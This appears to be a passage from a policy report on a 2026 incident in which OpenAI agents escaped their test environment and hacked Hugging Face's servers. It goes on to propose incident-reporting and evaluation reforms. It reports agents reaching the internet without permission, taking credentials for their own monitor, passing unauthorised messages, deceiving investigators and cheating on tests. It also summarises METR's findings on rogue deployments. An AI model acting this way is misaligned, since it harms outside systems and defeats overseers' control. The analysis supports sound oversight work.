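OpenAI's later work supports the employees on this point. After the incident, it put records of some of the runs through the automated reviewer it uses in its products, and the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Whether it would have worked in practice also depends on how often it flags harmless runs. If it wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million runs, and staff who had cleared several hundred of those might well have cleared a real alarm too.

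AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes complaints that other staff made to OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's technical secrets. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of the employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

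OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and that its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said it kept much of its most sensitive work, including its model weights, outside its main code repository.

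These complaints were about people getting in rather than models getting out, as happened in July, so they don't show that staff had predicted the incident for years. They do show a similar choice between speed and security. The reporting followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The arrest made old security complaints newsworthy and may have sharpened people's memories of them.

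In August, after the break-in, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. California's voters similarly paid for levees only after Hurricane Katrina. If OpenAI could spare that many engineers in August, it could presumably have spared a few in the spring.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn may affect whether staff keep writing such emails. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

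### What California alleges

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. California wants a court order against unfair business practices, repayment of money people lost through them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

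OpenAI replied in a statement to CNBC that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified. That last point has some support, since Sabin reported that Anthropic and Meta had both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. But similar incidents at other companies do not address the allegation that OpenAI ignored signs of this one.

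The figure of 80 could support either criticism or a defence of OpenAI. If staff knew of dozens of escapes before July, they knew the test environment leaked, and restarting the tests after two days looks reckless. But if, say, four of the 80 escapes had reached another company, staff would have seen 19 harmless escapes for every harmful one, and each harmless one would have made the next alert look more routine. Shuttle managers were similarly reassured when damaged seals held. If OpenAI instead arrived at the figure afterwards by searching old records, it is little evidence of what anyone knew in June.

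Outsiders had no way to count such events at the time. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who pointed out that a company feels much more pressure to disclose an incident that harms somebody else than one confined to its own systems. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover an unreleased model, so the law may not have required disclosure either.

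### An outside investigation with limits

OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, to examine how its models had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. When the first data proved inadequate, OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run further experiments. They worked from an agreed list of questions about activity between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI had the right to redact their report. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

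The investigators had too little time to read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a smaller part in the incident. They found that it sometimes described the agents' deceptive behaviour too mildly. OpenAI covered the cost of the work, which would have been about $400,000 at its normal prices.

OpenAI calls this an independent investigation. Critics object that the company has too much influence over the investigators because it can redact their report and refuse them access next time. Other readers accept that the terms were narrow but think the result is much better than OpenAI's account alone. The published analysis contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company's right to redact it raises more doubt about its completeness than its accuracy.

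The limit on the dates that METR and Redwood examined matters more for a history of warnings than the redactions do. It excluded the observation in May, the decision of 27 June and the incident of 5 July. METR and Redwood also studied the models' behaviour, not the managers'. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main public evidence of who knew what before the tests resumed. The lawsuit may produce more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents.

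### How clear were the signs?

OpenAI admitted only that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's headline made the much stronger claim that the signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, six days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but that response failed, and an earlier one of the same kind would probably have failed too. Even stopping the run on 27 June would have left other tests running, along with the training in which models had learned to use the message board.

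Constantin also wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team knew, and a court could reasonably ask whether that means the company knew. But that question obscures the most important failure here, that the knowledge did not spread within the company.

Some of the most striking evidence did not exist in usable form before the incident. OpenAI later searched millions of records of its models at work and found that attempts to probe the systems around a task, and unauthorised messages between agents, had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Evidence of that rise would have been a strong warning in June, but nobody knew then that an agent leaving a note in a shared folder was worth counting. OpenAI found the rise only after it had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its search methods.

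Cheating on tests did not stand out as a warning sign either, because it was common. According to CNAS, METR had recently found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. Staff who had seen many cases of cheating, nearly all harmless to outsiders, had some reason to regard another as a nuisance.

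Anyone judging the June decision fairly would also need to know what other alerts on-call staff handled that month and how many came to nothing. A judge or jury will hear California's case knowing the outcome, as the student jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment did.

### The seven questions

| Question | Employees' emails | Alert of 27 June | Alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
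| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, top executives | Yes, on-call staff, who advised on stopping the test | Yes, responders and then executives |
| Did it name an action and a date? | It implied closer monitoring, with no known date | No, it only reported activity | No, it only reported activity |
| Who would bear the cost of acting? | Teams with a release date to meet | The same teams | The same teams, but OpenAI's own systems were now at risk |
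| Who had to prove their case? | People who wanted more monitoring | People who wanted to stop the test | From 20 July, people who wanted to restart it |
| Did the addressee owe an answer? | Executives gave one, but it changed nothing | Staff investigated, as their job required | Staff investigated, as their job required |
| Could the sender go over the addressee's head? | Yes, to the board, and later to the press | Staff could have told senior managers | Staff did tell senior managers |
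| Had earlier alarms proved false? | No public disaster had followed earlier tests | Earlier escapes had done no obvious harm | No, the compromise of 5 July was real |

The late-May observation fails the first question, so the others hardly apply. The emails are a harder case for anyone who thinks a duty to respond is enough, because the executives did respond, citing the release schedule. A rule requiring an answer would have changed nothing unless someone with no stake in that schedule had also read the answer and had the power to reject it.

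The burden of proof changed only after the break-in. Tests resumed on 7 July once responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and OpenAI's account mentions no requirement to show that the agents would stay contained. After 20 July, each piece of work could restart only in a restricted environment with monitoring and review, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not get automatic clearance. If the same rule had applied two weeks earlier, someone would have had to ask how the agents had been behaving since the spring, and the team that saw the message board in May could have told them.

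## Designing AI incident reporting so that reports change decisions

The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 had no clear legal duty to tell anyone outside the company. California already required developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents. New York had passed a similar law that had not yet taken effect, and Illinois followed in July. Whether reports under these laws change anything depends on which events must be reported, who reads the reports and what those readers must do in response.

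### The rules so far

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

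Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has happened. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same deadline. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day.

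The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it | What the recipient must do |
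|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Cal OES | Review it; publish anonymised totals yearly from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Review it; consider telling the attorney general; publish a yearly report from 2028 |
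| Illinois (from January 2027) | Same | Same definition | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Review it; publish a yearly report from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to reply |

None of the three American laws requires the office to answer the developer, investigate or warn other companies. Officials must read each report, but they can then legally file it and do nothing more.

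### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

All three states count the same four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
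4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to bring out does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

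In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Constantin. They did much of this within 13 hours. Lawmakers had this kind of conduct in mind, a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

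The state's answer is defensible, but the fourth category leaves room for argument. The agents had obtained credentials for the tool that monitored them, and outside investigators found that some had behaved deceptively. ExploitGym, the test they were taking, was designed to bring out hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI itself, so the exception for tests does not clearly apply. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and that one break-in with no injuries does not demonstrate a higher risk of mass casualties. The law doesn't specify how much evidence of increased risk is enough, and the company makes the first judgement.

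The definition also produces odd results. A developer would have to report an incident in which a model escaped and broke one person's wrist, but would have to report one in which a model escaped and stole $900 million only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

The EU's AI Act may not have covered the incident at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the hacking. The exclusion would not apply to a model already on sale in Europe, so the smaller part that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played in the incident could matter. California's SB 53 does cover unreleased models, because it applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, but the incident fell below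 its severity threshold.

### How the threshold got so high

Lawmakers in California and New York had considered wider definitions. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes, lists amendments made on 5 September 2025. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

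The RAISE Act originally had a much wider definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted an event as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm and was one of several listed kinds. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. OpenAI's agents did the first, and the July break-in involved the second, so a developer would have found it hard to deny that the incident qualified.

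That bill also had a gap, because it covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply to an unreleased model built in California.

New York never tested the wider definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed and replaced the original article. The four categories in the Senate's *Definitions* (2026) match California's word for word. Matching definitions make compliance easier for companies, but they also mean that an event too mild to report in one state is too mild to report in the other two.

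### What OpenAI and California want to change

In August 2026, a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had lobbied against the law the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

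Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb these costs, which could protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a company can have selfish reasons for a good proposal, and before the incident OpenAI's own employees had asked for monitoring during testing. The proposal's larger weakness is that OpenAI's existing monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff let the test continue, so better monitoring would have produced more alerts for the same people to judge.

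Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in September 2026. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

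- The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own more powerful successors.

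Lawmakers have yet to turn these recommendations into rules. The shutdown power has attracted attention, but its value depends on the reporting proposal. OpenAI had already stopped the tests by the time California could have learned of the July break-in from the news. For a shutdown order to have been useful, officials would have needed to hear from OpenAI in June.

### Reporting events before anyone is hurt

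A reporting threshold based on harm hides most of the evidence about a rare danger. If a certain kind of escape harms an outsider one time in 20, there is only a 40% chance that any of the first ten escapes will do harm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An office that hears only about harm would probably have no reports by then, while one that also hears about near misses would have ten and could ask why the same thing keeps happening.

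A better threshold would name events that engineers can recognise from their records, whatever the consequences. Three would cover most of what went wrong at OpenAI:

- An agent reaches a network or computer system that its developer has not authorised it to use.
- An agent uses a password or other credential that nobody gave it.
- An agent disables, alters or evades the tools that monitor it.

An engineer can check each item on this list against a log in an afternoon. Deciding whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" takes much longer, and people under pressure to keep a test running have a reason to decide that it doesn't. The list would also exclude ordinary cheating on tests, which is so common among leading models that reporting every case would overwhelm any office.

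The definition of an incident would need a way to change, because nobody in May knew that agents leaving notes for one another was a danger sign. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Lawmakers could add the definition of an incident to that review.

### People who notice something odd

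A list of reportable events will miss the ones nobody has thought of yet, so a voluntary channel should catch those. NASA's reporting system for pilots is a good model. In a similar system for AI, a researcher who found an improvised message board could describe it without first deciding what kind of incident it was.

Current law protects few of the people likely to make such a report. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who fixes servers and finds an unauthorised administrator might fail both tests, though the state's general whistleblower law may still help.

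*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late changes to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Industry groups had a different objection. They told lawmakers that phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective and asked for a bright line, according to the California Legislature. A list of named events would give both sides something they want, since both the employee who reports one and the company would know that the law applies.

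SB 53 and the Illinois act both require a large developer to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must send those who report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports and responses with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. If covered employees use this route, directors should therefore hear about complaints like the emails that OpenAI's executives answered by pointing to the release schedule. But quarterly reports could come too late. The agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after the late-May observation, so directors might have first learned of the danger from the newspapers.

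### Who should receive the reports

Pilots' preference for reporting to NASA rather than the FAA suggests that a voluntary channel should be separate from anyone who can punish the reporter. Compulsory reports can go to a regulator, as they do in the nuclear industry. An AI agent's escape, like a reactor fault, usually leaves records, though someone has to check them sometimes.

States differ in who receives AI incident reports. California sends them to an emergency office and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, though either may pass reports to other parts of government. The New York office that receives reports must consider passing them to the attorney general. In Illinois, reports go to both the attorney general and the emergency agency. The Illinois arrangement may be fine for companies' compulsory reports, but voluntary reports of near misses will be scarce if the first person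 to read them can sue.

Cal OES already invites developers and members of the public to report confidentially through its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* web page, within the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The law says Cal OES must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. In July, Hugging Face counted as a member of the public. A company whose systems an AI agent has attacked is probably the best-informed and least conflicted witness, so Cal OES should be required to review its report.

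### Staff who can read the reports

England's health service received two million reports a year and had only a few people to read them. There would be far fewer AI incident reports, at least at first. Suppose ten developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, about the number of incidents that California's lawsuit attributes to OpenAI. If two analysts spent a day on each of the 800 reports, the work would require 1,600 days of staff time a year, or about seven full-time analysts, who would cost $1.4 million a year at $200,000 each.

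California's Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the Cal OES work to cost perhaps the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, so seven analysts would be affordable. But that estimate assumed a harm-based threshold with very few reports, and the number of AI agents is growing quickly. With ten times as many events, the office would need 70 analysts or a good way to pick out the reports that matter. Illinois makes large developers share the cost of running its act, which seems better than relying on a state budget because the income can rise with the workload.

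*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people who wrote it have since moved to Anthropic, an AI funder and Cal OES itself, and one adviser now works at OpenAI. These jobs may give them an interest in the outcome, and the moves also show how few people have the expertise a new office would be trying to hire.

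A small office can still compare reports from different companies, which no developer can do. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked real systems during testing. If the three companies had reported their near misses to one office in the spring, an analyst might have seen a pattern in what each company saw as a minor problem of its own.

### A deadline that fits the danger

Most deadlines that safety bodies set would be too long for AI incidents. The US Transportation Department has 90 days to answer the NTSB. Counted from 26 May, that period would have ended on 24 August, more than a month after the break-in. A British coroner allows 56 days for a reply, which would have ended on 21 July, the day after OpenAI began telling people what had happened.

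A workable rule would give the developer 72 hours to report and 14 more days to reply to the office's questions. The reply should state what the developer has changed, or why it has changed nothing. The office should check that the developer has done what it said, because replies can be empty promises, as happened after the Lakanal House fire. Experiments on how cities use evidence suggest that organisations are more likely to keep up new practices that fit into an existing routine, so developers could report progress in the summaries they already send Cal OES every quarter.

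Within a few days of receiving a report, the office should also tell the person who filed it whether it is looking into the matter, and give reasons if it isn't. Staff who report something and hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

A second similar event should shift the burden of proof to the developer. After one escape, a developer could reasonably fix the hole and continue, but after a second from the same test, it should not be allowed to resume the test until it has shown that its agents will stay contained. OpenAI adopted something close to this rule in late July, after three warnings and a break-in.

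### Alerts and investigations

California will publish its first anonymised totals in 2027, so even if the late-May observation had met the threshold, other companies would have waited at least seven months to read about it, and might have learned little more than that an incident had occurred. The office should also be able to alert developers within days, describing the weakness and the agents' behaviour without naming the company.

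Because the industry has so few large developers, competitors will often guess which company had the problem, even if the report is anonymous. Reports should therefore leave out irrelevant details, but they should still describe the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request and lawmakers used as the basis for SB 53, recommended warning the companies able to fix a weakness before disclosing its details more widely.

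For the few most revealing cases, an independent investigator needs the power to examine the records. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not trace the events back to May. SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand logs or interview staff. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but a lawsuit is meant to establish whether a company broke the law, and a company facing one will volunteer as little as it can. An investigator modeled on the NTSB would ask what happened and what other developers should change.

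### Following one observation through

On 26 May 2026, a team at a large AI company sees an agent using a message board that agents have improvised, and agents reaching the internet without permission. Under the rules in force that day, a team member who wants to report this outside the company has several routes, but none works well.

The observation was not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the evidence of deception was thin. The company's next quarterly summary to Cal OES might have mentioned it, but only if someone had included it in a formal assessment of catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protection would have depended on the team member's job and on how dangerous the board looked at the time. The public portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents, so an official could properly have set this one aside. Europe's rules probably did not apply to an unreleased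 model. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and under their identical definitions the result would have been the same as in California.

| Date | What happened under the present rules | What the proposed design would require |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees the message board and the internet access | Unauthorised internet access is on the list, so a 72-hour clock starts |
| 29 May | Nothing due | The company reports, and names the person who will answer questions |
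| Early June | Nothing due | Two analysts read the report, telephone the team and ask which other tests share the same network |
| 12 June | Nothing due | The company replies with what it has changed, or its reasons for changing nothing |
| 27 June | Responders find the board again and let the test run on | The company files a second report; the analysts match it to the first, and the test stops until the company shows that its agents are contained |
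| 5 July | Responders find an unauthorised administrator; tests resume two days later | If the test is somehow still running, a third report brings in investigators |
| 11 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | The company has had six weeks and at least two outside prompts to prevent this |

The proposed design might have failed too. The team in May may not have realised that it had seen anything reportable, and OpenAI's first fix, in July, did not hold. If each report had only a one-in-three chance of producing a fix that works, three reports would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one (1 − (2/3)³). That figure is too optimistic, because whatever made a company dismiss the first report would make it more likely to dismiss the next, but three reports would still be more likely to produce a working fix than one.

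Much of the benefit would come before any official read the report. To file it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to find out who was responsible for the agents' behaviour and tell them about the board. On 27 June, a search of earlier reports would have shown the responders that colleagues had seen the same board a month before.

### Four objections

A lower threshold would produce more reports, some of them trivial, and the most practical objection is that they would overwhelm the office. But the estimate above suggests that a small team could read several hundred a year. The office can also raise its threshold later if it receives too many reports, whereas an office that never receives near misses can't tell that its threshold is too high.

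Companies also worry about legal exposure. A plaintiff's lawyer would quickly ask for any document stating that a company's agents broke out of their test environment. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages while still letting courts consider the underlying facts. AI reports could have the same protection. A developer that reported a near miss on time could also avoid a fine for the event, unless its conduct was reckless or deliberate or the event injured somebody.

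Protecting those who report incidents would work better if companies that hide them had a real chance of being caught. California's maximum penalty is $1 million. If a developer thought it had a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, far less than the cost of delaying a major model by a week. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check that they follow their own safety plans. Those auditors could also compare a sample of agent logs with the incident reports the company filed.

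Business groups have raised concerns about trade secrets and security. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told lawmakers that leaked summaries of internal risks could help criminals or foreign governments. The danger is real, since a file listing how AI agents escape from each big company would be worth stealing. The laws already exempt the reports from public records requests, and California asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A near-miss report needs no more than that, and analysts could examine the technical details at the company's offices.

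The same groups complained that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. But SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later, and an early report that is partly wrong is more useful than an accurate one that arrives after the break-in.

Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, could make the debate moot. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that President Trump has signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told California lawmakers that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI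 has since endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

California and New York have prepared for a federal reporting scheme by letting developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, if it is at least roughly as strict and the state has approved it. California could approve a federal rule that doesn't require developers to report to the state, and then stop hearing about incidents. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send the state a copy of every report they file with the federal government. California could add the same requirement in one sentence.

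## Designing AI evaluation bodies whose findings are used

An AI evaluation body is any organisation outside a developer's product teams that tests AI models or reviews the developer's safety claims. It can investigate directly, whereas an office that collects incident reports depends on companies to tell it what happened. Three of the best known evaluation bodies in late 2026 are the Californian non-profit METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of them can stop a company from releasing a model, so their findings make a difference only if someone with that power uses them.

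### Who they are and what they may publish

METR relies on donors, and its *Updates* page lists commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR says AI companies also give it access to their models and free use of them, so it needs their goodwill but not their money.

METR's right to publish has varied from one agreement to the next. Some early agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval. The companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could not veto the report, but they could withhold confidential facts or quietly drop out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, although Anthropic didn't remove anything.

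In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Three weeks later, METR stated its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR was at least able to list important evidence that it could not discuss.

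The AI Security Institute is a government-funded research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, sometimes with safeguards switched off. It has also published its own failures. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute disclosed in August that AI agents had taken 17 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

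CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the wider federal arrangements are also voluntary. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want the government to clarify that the framework under Executive Order 14409 covers models as soon as a company uses them internally, as well as before a planned release. The White House has also announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not releasing it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

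| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; like an employee's at Anthropic since October 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Funding | Donors, plus free use of companies' models | UK government | US government |
| Right to publish | Its own conclusions, under the newest terms, with redactions | Publishes test results, as a government body | Publishes as a government body |
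| Power over a release | None | None | None |

### The report that came out in May

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company had given METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

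The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or seem to finish.

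That was a good description of what happened next at OpenAI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working mostly on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved. A week after the report came out, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and 53 days after the report, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

METR gave each company a private version of the report, but the terms it described did not oblige anyone to reply, and it acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The companies may have made changes in private, but OpenAI still ran its hacking test, ExploitGym, in June and July without closer monitoring. The visible changes came after the break-in, when OpenAI invited METR to investigate and Anthropic offered its evaluators a desk.

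The companies had some excuse. The 44 incidents were examples collected from published documents, the companies' private reports and METR's own tests, so nobody could calculate from them how often agents misbehave. The companies already knew about some of them. By the time of the break-in, the assessment had been over for 17 weeks, and OpenAI's newest models had changed since then.

METR mainly recommended that outside assessments become a regular practice across the industry. This was sensible, but it did not include any action that a manager at OpenAI could take that week about a particular test.

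Part of the report could even have reassured that manager. METR had found that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or survive a determined effort to shut them down. The second finding held up in July, when OpenAI tried to stop the agents and succeeded. But the protection depended on somebody investigating, and in June OpenAI's responders had let the test continue.

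METR also softened the report in places to preserve its working relationships. It contested few of the companies' redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The nuclear industry's INPO relied on such comparisons, made in private, to embarrass chief executives into acting.

### A threshold written in advance

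A trigger is a test result or event, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, contains several triggers. Under the framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

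In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to reach its Critical cyber threshold. SecurityWeek reported that the rating required extra safeguards before release, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. OpenAI had decided 33 months earlier what the rating would mean, before it had a valuable model waiting for release. Deciding this in advance helped, as it did with the alert levels at Pinatubo.

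The UK's AI Security Institute checked the rating three months later. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, broke in without human help in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

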